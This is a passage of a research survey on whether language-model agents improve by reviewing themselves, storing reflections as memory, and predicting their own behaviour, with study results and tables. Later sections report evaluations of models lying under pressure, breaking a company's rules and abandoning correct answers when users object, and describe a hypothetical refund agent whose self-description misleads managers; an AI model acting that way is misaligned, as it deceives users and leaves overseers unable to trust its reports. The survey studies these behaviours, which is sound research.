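Some early experiments looked encouraging partly because the models had no chance to change their right answers. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and let them retry only the ones they got wrong, so scores could not fall. The models also saw the correct answer while writing their reflections, although the researchers removed it from the text before the next attempt. GPT-4 rose from 78.6% to 87.6% with an explanation of its error, and to 82.7% when it learned only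 that it had been wrong. In the latter case, it corrected 19% of its errors, less than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options.

In the best-known criticism, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues argued that reported gains from self-review could come from hidden outside feedback, such as the experimenter stopping the loop as soon as the answer is right. Without such feedback, review could make reasoning worse.

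Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, ran a stricter test. GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to each question, criticised each one, and then gave a final answer after reading all the answers and criticisms. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. A control version that read the four answers without any criticism scored 80.8%, so the criticism seems to have caused the loss. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, criticism helped. Criticism did the most harm on questions where the first answers were usually right, as the two-state model would predict.

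*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that covers more methods and newer models. The first row below gives average accuracy without review, and the others give the change in percentage points. RCI and Self-Refine rely on the model's own criticism. Reflexion, which also stores lessons for later attempts, appears with and without outside tools. RARR searches for evidence and revises the answer to fit it.

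| | Combining facts (HotpotQA) | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | Hard science (GPQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80.8% | 80.0% | 18.6% | 86.5% | 75.1% |
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 |
| Reflexion, no tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −10.1 |
| Reflexion, with tools | +7.2 | +2.3 | +8.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 |
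| RARR | +4.7 | +0.6 | +18.3 | +2.5 | +7.7 |

The results depend heavily on the method. Reflexion lowered scores on school maths by nearly 19 points without tools and raised them by 3 points with tools. Tie and colleagues suggest that Reflexion was built around outside feedback, and that weaker models got stuck on wrong answers without that feedback.

The large gains on GPQA warrant some caution. The test usually offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%. An average of 18.6% on first answers suggests that many failed because of something other than poor reasoning, such as formatting. A second pass could fix those answers without better scientific reasoning. Tie and colleagues also did not compare the methods with a vote over independent attempts using the same amount of compute. No method in Mirzaei's experiments reliably beat such a vote.

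For three of the harder tasks, they measured repairs and losses separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed a pool of right and wrong answers from several models. On AQUA, a set of algebra word problems, it used a method in which it wrote and answered its own checking questions. This repaired 36.0% of the wrong answers and spoiled 8.0% of the right ones. At those rates, repeated reviews would move accuracy toward a limit of 82%, and Claude's accuracy without any review was already 81%. On HotpotQA, the limit is 89% and the starting accuracy was 88%. If the same rates held for Claude's own answers, each round would change 12% or 13% of them from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but average accuracy would barely change. Outside evidence improved both rates on AQUA. RARR, which uses such evidence, repaired 49.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 4.3% of the right ones, which raises the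 limit to 92%.

The same kind of churn lies behind a modest gain in *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026), which tested GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, most with a planted error. Asking the model to reconsider raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.2%. It corrected 32.4% of its wrong answers, or 13.5% of all tasks. Since the net gain was only 2.8 points, it must also have replaced correct answers with wrong ones on nearly 11% of the tasks, so almost a quarter of the outcomes changed in total.

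Wu and colleagues also counted oscillation, which they define as an answer that changes and then changes back. It occurred in 14.5% of tasks under simple requests to reconsider and in 11.2% under Self-Refine. Their own system keeps earlier versions, returns to one if its estimate of the error rises, and stops when it detects oscillation. It reached 79.8% accuracy with 3.6% oscillation. Without the component that decides when to stop, oscillation rose to 10.3%. The benchmark uses the same error categories that their system looks for, which probably inflates the system's results, but the result suggests that much of the instability comes from having no good rule for when to stop revising.

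### Detecting, locating and fixing errors

A review can fail because the model doesn't notice the mistake, looks in the wrong place, or cannot produce a better answer. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested for each of these failures separately on 500 school maths problems, using each model's wrong answers.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
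| Number of errors | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Repaired in one review | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Repaired when given its own guess at the location | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku called only a tenth of its wrong answers wrong, yet it corrected more of them than GPT-3.5, which recognised most of its errors. Evidently, a model can fix a mistake just by solving the problem again. The recognition scores are hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

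GPT-3.5 and Claude were worse at repairing errors when given their own guesses about where the errors were, perhaps because the guesses were poor or led them to repeat the faulty reasoning. Li says these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with them and five without.

Li's main claim is that stronger models are worse at repairing their mistakes because the mistakes they still make are "deeper". By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, while more than three quarters of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. The evidence is thin because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the uncertainty ranges for the three repair rates overlap.

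The results over three rounds fit the claim better. If each round independently repaired the same share of the remaining errors as the single review did, three rounds would repair 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude's and 42% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 and Claude came close to these figures. DeepSeek repaired only 20%, perhaps because it would make most of its remaining errors every time.

This experiment also gives no information about k. At DeepSeek's starting accuracy, correcting 16.7% of errors would raise overall accuracy only if the review made fewer than about 1.1% of right answers wrong. GPT-3.5 could change over 13% of its right answers to wrong ones and still be more accurate overall.

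Much of an agent's work has many acceptable results and a set of rules to follow, unlike school maths, where each problem has one right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people are drawn to 10 cents as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

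Each model had to supply four questions that were not already in the published tests. Three of the eight models also judged all the questions. For each failed question, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. As in Renze and Guven's experiment, the models retried only their failures, so the share could not fall.

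When models had to invent questions, 17% of first attempts passed. The later gain implies that about 13% of retries passed, so an attempt after reflection was no more likely to succeed than a first attempt. When models could use existing trick questions from outside the published tests, retries did better, with about 44% passing compared with 29% of first attempts. Weatherhead and colleagues attribute such differences to how many plausible wrong answers a task allows.

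When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before in 85% of cases, compared with 75% expected by chance because a few kinds of failure were so common. In one session, o4-mini picked a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it did not belong to the test. After reflecting, it justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again.

### Missing errors in one's own text

A model may correct an error in text presented as someone else's but leave the same error uncorrected in its own output. Tsui measured this gap in correction rates, called the *self-correction blind spot*, in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) by planting identical errors in both kinds of text. The blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning.

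Planted errors are artificial, so Tsui also used errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. The models caught some of these errors when Tsui presented their text to them as coming from an outside source, which shows that they had the knowledge needed to find those errors.

One possible cause of this blind spot is that training data contain few examples of writers stopping to correct their own mistakes. On one set of maths problems, models used words that signal a correction almost three times as often in response to errors from outside as to their own. When Tsui inserted such a word into a model's output, even just "But" or "However", the model corrected itself more often. This suggests that the blind spot is partly a tendency to continue from what the model has already written, similar to the copying that Gumaan found after failed tool calls.

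One remedy is to have a new session review the work without seeing how it was produced. Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. The model wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found.

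| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Song first reported, based on the first run, that reviewing in a fresh session beat every alternative. A revised version of the paper excludes one run because most of its recorded findings also appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The revision's only firm claim is that a review in a fresh session finds errors better than a second review in the same session. Its advantage over a single review in the same session is too small to distinguish from chance.

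The scores for the fresh session varied by more than 13 points between runs, while the averages of the four conditions differed by only 7. Running each condition once could therefore have produced almost any ranking. Even the best condition found only about a quarter of the planted errors, although some of the misses may come from the automatic scoring, which matched reported errors to real ones by line number and shared keywords.

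A fresh session removes the anchoring effect of the earlier conversation, but also the evidence of what the user wanted. Single reviews in the same session found 18% of the errors that depended on how someone would use the piece, compared with 13% in a fresh session. Song did not test that difference for significance.

### Models that review themselves unprompted

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often check it without being asked, so a separate review might be unnecessary. Tie and colleagues found that extra methods changed the scores of DeepSeek-V3 very little. They class it as a reasoning model because its developers trained it partly on patterns of checking from another model, DeepSeek-R1. But it also started with some of the highest scores in their study, so it had fewer errors to correct. In Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment, the models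 marketed for reasoning gained no more from reflection than the others.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's chain of thought, let the model continue, and compared the conclusion of its reasoning with its final answer. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of school maths problems. Yet in 55% to 78% of problems, they gave the right final answer after their reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected itself much more often, in 43% of school problems and 82% of competition problems.

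The silent recoveries persisted on newly written problems, which suggests that the models weren't just remembering the answers. They also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models could not have ignored the corrupted reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it in their output. The researchers also extracted a direction in the models' activations that separates recoveries from ordinary runs. Pushing the activations along this direction made the models better at spotting mistakes, and pushing them the opposite way made the models worse at it.

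The models were far less successful at correcting their own errors. When unaltered reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in at most 11% of cases. Right conclusions led to wrong answers less than 1% of the time. The last step is very consistent because it passes on nearly every conclusion, right or wrong. This comparison excludes any mistakes the models caught earlier in their reasoning.

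A planted error probably conflicts with what the model would have worked out, while the model's own error often comes from a misunderstanding it still has when it checks. If so, tests with planted errors overstate how well self-review works in ordinary use. The models tested have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 may do better.

### Do repeated runs agree more?

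Most of these experiments measured accuracy. Only a few can say anything about run-to-run variance.

| Study | Could review spoil a right answer? | What it measured about variation |
|---|---|---|
| Renze and Guven | No | Nothing |
| Li | No | Nothing |
| Tie and colleagues | Yes | Right and wrong answers changed by a review |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Five samples per question, averaged into accuracy |
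| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Changes between rounds of one run |
| Weatherhead and colleagues | No | Spread between sessions |
| Song | Not applicable (the reviews only listed errors) | Scores from up to three runs |
| *Refining Over Resampling* | Yes | Agreement among eight runs |

In Weatherhead and colleagues' study, scores varied more between sessions after reflection for four models and less for the other four. The sessions also differed in task and prompt, and the scores after reflection are averages over several strategies, which tends to reduce variation. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that reflection made the models more consistent.

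*Refining Over Resampling* comes closest to a direct test. Four small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, attempted each maths problem eight times, then put every attempt through four rounds of criticism and correction. The eight final answers still differed on 80% of the questions for the most consistent model and on 95% to 97% for the other three. This measure is strict, since one different answer out of eight counts as disagreement, but it shows that repeated review does not lead every run to the same answer.

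One geometry problem from the study shows that a model's answer can stay the same while its reasoning changes. The right answer is 28°, and five of the eight attempts ended with it. Another attempt had the right answer after two rounds but changed it to a wrong one in the fourth, when the criticism did not identify the new error. In an attempt that gave 28° throughout, the reasoning placed the 124° angle at one corner of the triangle, then at another, then back at the first. Its second-round criticism proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle −34°.

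For some models and rounds, corrections to single attempts did more harm than good. Voting over eight reviewed attempts still usually beat voting over eight unreviewed ones. On a 500-problem set, for example, the strongest model's score rose from 79.0% to 81.6%, though the reviewed attempts used far more computation. Voting discards errors that only a few attempts share, so the final answer can improve even when individual corrections are unreliable.

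Criticism can also weaken a model's tendency to choose the most common answer. In Li, Yang and Ettinger's experiment, GPT-3.5 usually chose the most common answer when it read several candidates. It did so less often after criticising each one, which lowered its accuracy on questions where the majority was usually right. An agent that needs consistent answers would do better to review its attempts separately and then select the answer that appears most often.

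## What happens when an agent stores its reflections and reuses them?

Storing a reflection extends its effects, good or bad, to later attempts. Researchers have seen stored lessons both help and harm agents, sometimes with the same method.

### How Reflexion works

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced the best-known design. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and works entirely through the text the model reads:

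1. The agent attempts a task.
2. An evaluator returns a signal, often just success or failure. The evaluator may be a simple program, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The software saves the lesson, restarts the task and adds the lesson to the agent's prompt. The memory holds only the last one to three lessons.

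In one household simulation, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, then went to another desk and failed to use a lamp there. It recorded that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should start there. It succeeded on the second attempt.

Over 12 rounds of retries, an agent built on GPT-3 solved 130 of 134 such household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. The software made the agent reflect whenever it kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. An agent that restarted without lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-4 improved from 80% to 91%. On 100 HotpotQA questions, with access to Wikipedia search, it improved from 39% to 51%, but it retried only the questions it had failed, as in Renze and Guven's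 experiment.

Reflections helped only when the agent had some evidence to work from. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% when it wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. It stayed at 60% when it ran tests without reflecting, and fell to 52% when it reflected without tests. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to harmful edits by an agent that couldn't tell when its program was already right. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent wrote unhelpful reflections and showed no sign of improving after four rounds, so the researchers stopped the runs.

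### Lessons that freeze

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, went back to the public Reflexion logs to see what the agents had written. They describe a failure they call *memory confabulation*: the agent stores a false account of its task or its failure, then keeps acting on that account even though the software shows it the correct task at the start of every attempt. To find cases, they measured how often an agent's reflections repeated themselves:

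repetition rate = (reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (number of reflections − 1)

Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory "frozen" when at least half of the agent's reflections after the first are near copies of earlier ones. A near copy scores at least 0.85 on a measure of text similarity. If an agent writes five reflections and two of the last four are near copies, the rate is 2/4 = 0.5, so the memory counts as frozen.

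The household logs came from GPT-3.5, which had up to 15 attempts at each of the 134 tasks. It wrote at least one reflection on 50 tasks, and 16 of those had frozen memories. The frozen tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and the repetition rate correlated strongly with the number of attempts (0.81). Part of that correlation is expected because each new reflection has more earlier ones to resemble.

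None of the 121 reflections on the frozen tasks named the object the task was about. In the most extreme case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections concerned a tomato and a microwave.

A count of exactly zero is somewhat suspicious. The researchers took each task's target object from the name of its file, so if the files and logs were mismatched, every reflection would appear to concern the wrong task. Rerunning standard Reflexion with GPT-3.5 would show whether the count is correct, but the researchers used GPT-4o mini for their rerun. All 142 reflections in that rerun named the right object.

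Dixit and colleagues also report frozen memories in 55 of 67 WebShop tasks and 4 of 23 HumanEval problems. They suggest that the model has to invent a cause when it is told only that it failed, whereas a failed test identifies the cause. That is plausible, although shopping and programming differ in many other ways. Their HotpotQA figure, 46 of 100, is not comparable because it counts questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts. The 0.059 they list as the HotpotQA repetition rate is actually the share of wrong answers that the agent corrected from one attempt to the next.

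### Removing the memory or rewriting it

To test whether the memories caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 household tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt. They also tried two other ways of writing reflections. In one, the model had to quote the step that had failed. In the other, a program identified failed steps by looking for repeated actions and actions that got the response "Nothing happens", then added those steps to the reflection prompt.

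| Condition | Tasks solved within 10 attempts | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped | 2 of 16 | – | – |
| Model quotes the failed step | 2 of 16 | – | – |
| Program extracts the failures | 3 of 16 | 134 of 156 | 0.10 |
| Standard Reflexion, GPT-4o mini | 2 of 16 | 142 of 142 | 0.53 |

With its memory wiped, the agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory in the logs. These two tasks are the only causal evidence that memory did harm, and they compare a new run with an old one. The agent still failed the other 14 tasks without memory, which Dixit and colleagues take as a sign that those tasks were too hard for it.

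The old logs make that conclusion doubtful. The paper lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each of the 16 tasks, but counts none of the tasks as solved. The listed numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections, so they may be counts of reflections rather than attempts. If the agent eventually solved these tasks, it solved several of them sooner with supposedly false memories than with no memories.

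Extracting the failures cut the repetition rate from 0.64 to 0.10 and led to one more solution. It also raised the share of reflections naming the right object from zero to 86%, but the new prompt restated the task and asked for exact object names, which could have caused the increase by itself. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time and still repeated itself on most tasks, so an agent can get stuck without misremembering its task.

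On the four frozen programming problems, the researchers supplied the failed test and the type of error. The agent solved one problem it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved, so the total stayed at two. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems right away and wrote no reflections on them. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 on one and 1.00 on the other.

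### Why a false lesson can make an agent steadier

A stored lesson becomes part of the agent's next input. If the lesson leads the agent to repeat a failed action, the next record contains the same failure, and the model may well write the same lesson again. The agent's behaviour then varies less between attempts, and an observer who reads the memory can forecast that behaviour more easily, but the agent gets no closer to its goal. The self-fulfilling forecasts discussed earlier work the same way.

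A stored lesson can keep an agent from discovering that the lesson is wrong. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a software service always fails with a certain setting. The agent never tries that setting again, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. One proposed remedy is to make the agent cite specific past episodes for each reflection. Tayal and colleagues note that a lesson can also start out true and mislead the agent after its surroundings change.

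*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports on an agent in a simulated world whose memory file listed as "verified" the claim that jumping was useless for climbing. The file later included the advice that "Climbing is a dead end". Another agent's file contained a ten-step route up a structure called the Spire.

Stored lessons can make an agent steadier within a run and more variable between runs. Suppose an agent without memory succeeds at each of ten similar tasks independently with probability 0.8. Its number of successes has a variance of 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, or a standard deviation of about 1.3. A second agent forms a lesson at the start of each run, and its results don't vary within the run. It succeeds at all ten tasks in the 80% of runs where the lesson is sound and fails at all ten in the 20% where the lesson is false. Both agents average eight successes per run, but the second agent's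 total has a variance of 10² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, or a standard deviation of 4.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, observed this kind of split. Their agents answered questions by reading a sample of records from a store, then added their own answers to the store. Nothing ever left it. If a share f of the n records is false, and the agent's next record is false with probability G(f), then adding that record changes the false share on average by

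(G(f) − f) / (n + 1)

The share of false records in an agent's store grows whenever the agent, after reading the store, writes false records at a higher rate than that share. When 90% of the initial records were false, most runs ended with a store that was either mostly accurate or almost entirely false. If the outcomes had been evenly spread, 20.6% of the 220 runs would have ended in a middle range, but only 3.6% did. The first few steps usually determined which way a run went.

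Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with mostly false records in its store. A filter that admitted only records consistent with the rest of the store made the problem worse, because it rejected true records that contradicted the false majority.

These records were claims about the world. The researchers planted the initial falsehoods, so the experiment does not measure how often agents make errors on their own. The agents also read records picked at random, and picking them by relevance instead changed the share of runs that ended with a false store by 50 percentage points. When the store held only falsehoods about real facts, models copied them about 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best.

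### Tests with newer models

Reflexion itself still raises success rates. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested it in *More Memory, Worse Agents* with three recent open-weight models on household tasks, shopping and simulated science experiments. Average success rose in all nine combinations of model and task. With Gemma 4, it rose from 72.7% to 98.0% on household tasks but only from 44.2% to 44.5% on science experiments. The spread between three runs showed no clear trend, growing in five combinations, shrinking in three and staying the same in one.

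They then compared a version of the agent that saved its written guidance for later tasks with one that used the guidance once and discarded it, keeping only the raw records of past attempts and their outcomes. The table shows the average success and standard deviation over three runs.

| | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% ± 2.9 | 26.7% ± 6.1 |
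| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% ± 1.8 | 34.0% ± 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% ± 1.4 | 92.7% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% ± 2.0 | 47.3% ± 3.1 |

Discarding the guidance improved success in all four cases and reduced the spread in three. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the differences in success for Llama are large. Agents apparently do better when they reread what happened than when they rely on their earlier interpretation of it.

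*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that uses reflections during training. In most settings, keeping reflections for later episodes worked better than discarding them, and removing the reflection step altogether reduced performance the most. The paper warns that early, inaccurate reflections may persist when a model reflects poorly or its environment is complex and unpredictable.

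A lesson can be harmful even if nothing in the record is false. A good decision sometimes fails by bad luck, and a model may conclude that the decision was wrong. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 11 current models with 256 invented tasks. Each task offered two tools, one clearly more reliable over hundreds of past runs. In a scripted previous run, an agent used the more reliable tool, and it failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record and chose a tool.

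Models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they read the lesson, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. The lesson raised this rate by about 4 percentage points when the record stated that failures were independent, and by 18 when it did not. Switching tools is easier to defend without that statement, since a recent failure might mean that the tool has broken.

Bad luck affected the next choice in six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, by as much as 35 points. In the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect was small or absent. Telling the lesson's writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the overall rate of bad choices to 7.5%. A different instruction, which was the same after successes and failures and allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change, lowered it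 to 3.1%. Each model read a single lesson once, so the experiment doesn't measure how such errors would build up.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured variation over longer sequences of tasks in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. They gave web-browsing agents built on GPT-5 mini two kinds of memory: reusable procedures, and more general lessons from successes and failures. Each agent added to its memory as it worked through hundreds of tasks, and the researchers repeated the whole sequence three times. In 24 comparisons with an agent that had no memory, the standard deviation of the success rate was higher with memory in 17, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

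But the increase depends on the model. In a later comparison using only the general lessons, the spread rose in 8 of 12 cases for GPT-5 mini, 7 of 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two counts are close to what chance would produce, so memory doesn't reliably make agents more variable.

Task order had a clearer effect. In the benchmark's usual order, which puts easier tasks first, general lessons raised success by 1.5 percentage points, which could be noise. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, agents with those lessons scored about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Early failures on hard tasks may fill the memory with poor advice, though they could explain only part of the decline. Giving the lesson writer better information about the environment and the scoring recovered 31% of the loss.

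They also traced how an agent came to reuse one bad lesson. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface and ignores roads. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. Whether and when this happened varied by chance between runs, and the earlier it happened, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks.

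Memory can also change behaviour a great deal without improving judgement. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash play Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to line up five stones wins. Two runs without memory chose different moves in 46.7% of positions. Adding Reflexion memories changed the move in 59.8% to 78.2% of positions, depending on the set of memories. The share of good moves rose slightly, from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3% in positions from real games, but only because the model made fewer illegal moves. Its choices among legal moves did not improve in any of the 12 tests.

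### Agents that monitor their progress

*Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) describes a metacognitive agent that reconsiders its approach during a task, whereas Reflexion waits until the attempt is over. After each step, a language model scores the agent's progress from 0 to 10. Normally the agent makes a small adjustment to its approach every three steps. If five scores in a row fall below a threshold, it stops to diagnose the problem and write a new plan. It then follows that plan for five steps without the small adjustments, which would otherwise rewrite the plan before the agent had tried it.

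On the 134 household tasks, success rose from 46.3% to 88.1% with GPT-5 and from 35.1% to 75.4% with the much smaller Qwen-3-8B, but the baseline agents used far less computation. A fairer comparison is with a search method that used about the same number of model calls on Qwen-3-8B, plus a worked example, and reached 69.7%.

The researchers had not yet tested whether the timing of the diagnosis matters, but they planned to compare their agent with one that stops to diagnose at regular intervals and one that stops at random. Without that comparison, the gain could come from having two kinds of correction rather than from monitoring progress. They ran ten seeds to compare average success, not to find out whether the agent acted the same way each time.

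Wang and colleagues did run this kind of control on a simpler monitor. Their agent keeps a log of how well four ways of using past experience have worked: reading the raw records, imitating successful actions, planning from successes, and looking for mistakes to avoid. For each new task, it scores every option as

score = average past reward on similar tasks + c × √(log N / n)

where N is the number of similar past attempts it looks up, n is the number that used this option, and c sets how strongly it favours options it has rarely tried. The average gives more weight to recent attempts and to those most like the current task. The agent then picks the option with the highest score.

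With Qwen3-Coder-Next, this agent reached 96% on household tasks and 54% on shopping tasks, outperforming agents that always wrote the same kind of guidance and one that chose the kind at random. The best fixed kind differed between the two sets of tasks, so a record of what had worked was useful. That record of outcomes is the agent's entire self-model. The experiment suggests that it helps the agent succeed more often, but did not test whether it makes the agent's actions more repeatable.

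### Agents that keep a profile of themselves

Other designs store a description of the agent's character. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, 2026) proposes an agent whose reflections change its habits directly. The agent has four states (calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic) and a table of probabilities for moving between them. After each experience, a reflection adjusts the table to make states that suit the agent's experience more likely, and the agent gradually acquires a dominant state.

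Liu first simulated this without a language model, using groups of five initially identical agents. To measure how predictable their changes of state became, he used

determinism = 1 − H / log 4

where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next state. The measure is 0 when all four states are equally likely and 1 when the next state is certain. Over 600 steps, it rose from 0.25 to 0.84 in agents whose reflections changed their habits and stayed at 0.25 in those that only recorded them. When Liu made each agent's dominant state counterproductive, all 150 agents in the repeated runs switched to another, typically after about 150 steps. A self-reinforcing profile can therefore recover from a bad habit, at least when every reflection receives an accurate signal that the habit has stopped working.

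DeepSeek-Chat then received each simulated agent's profile and answered interview questions in the first person. Liu measured the similarity of two transcripts by dividing the number of distinct words they shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average overlap was 0.267 for agents with evolved profiles and 0.391 for controls. But DeepSeek-Chat had instructions to stay consistent with its profile, and the control profiles were nearly identical, so some difference between the groups was to be expected.

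The interviews therefore showed that the agents spoke more distinctively, but not that they acted more consistently. The increase in determinism came from simulated agents whose update rule reinforced their habits, and none of the experiments measured success on a task.

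## Are models' accounts of themselves accurate and steady?

A wrong self-model can mislead both the agent that acts on it and anyone who reads it. Suppose the refund agent describes itself as escalating every doubtful case, but it usually pays the refund. If it plans around this description, it may skip a check because it assumes a supervisor will look at the case later. A manager who trusts the description will expect more escalations than they get. If the agent's account of itself also changes from day to day, it becomes another source of variation.

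### Predicting one's own tendencies

*Strangers to Themselves*, from September 2026, tests whether models can describe how they tend to behave. Its nine evaluations cover behaviors such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. The researchers tested nine models from six labs, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

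Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under many conditions. The test of giving in measures how often the model drops a right answer when the user objects, and each condition is an academic subject. The researchers asked the model to predict its rate in each subject, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, while 0 means they don't indicate where the behaviour is more common. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, which counts as a correlation of 0.

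To test whether these predictions reflected anything particular to the model, the researchers compared them with predictions from other sources. The table shows the average correlation between each set of predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
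| The model's answer about itself, after reading its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside model's prediction from the same record | +0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, after reading the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, after reading the items | +0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

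More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. When a model could see the test items, its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers about itself; the difference between +0.28 and +0.24 is within the margin of error. The outside model made better use of a model's record than the model itself did.

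The figure of +0.35 is somewhat too favourable to the other models, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they described other models almost as well as they described the model itself.

Self-knowledge can only help where models differ. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour was its own with

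model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 0.56. On tests of ability it was only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. On tests of whether agents follow a company's rules it reached about 0.97, so a model with an accurate picture of itself could have done much better than the general forecast. Yet on the two tests of this kind, self-reports from a description correlated with behaviour at only +0.01 and +0.08. Reading the items raised this to +0.11 and +0.22, though for these tests the items showed only the start of a long interaction.

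A model's answers about the exact items still had a small correlation (+0.12) with its behaviour after the researchers removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict. Some of this may reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from the model reading the items in a way that the other models' average didn't capture.

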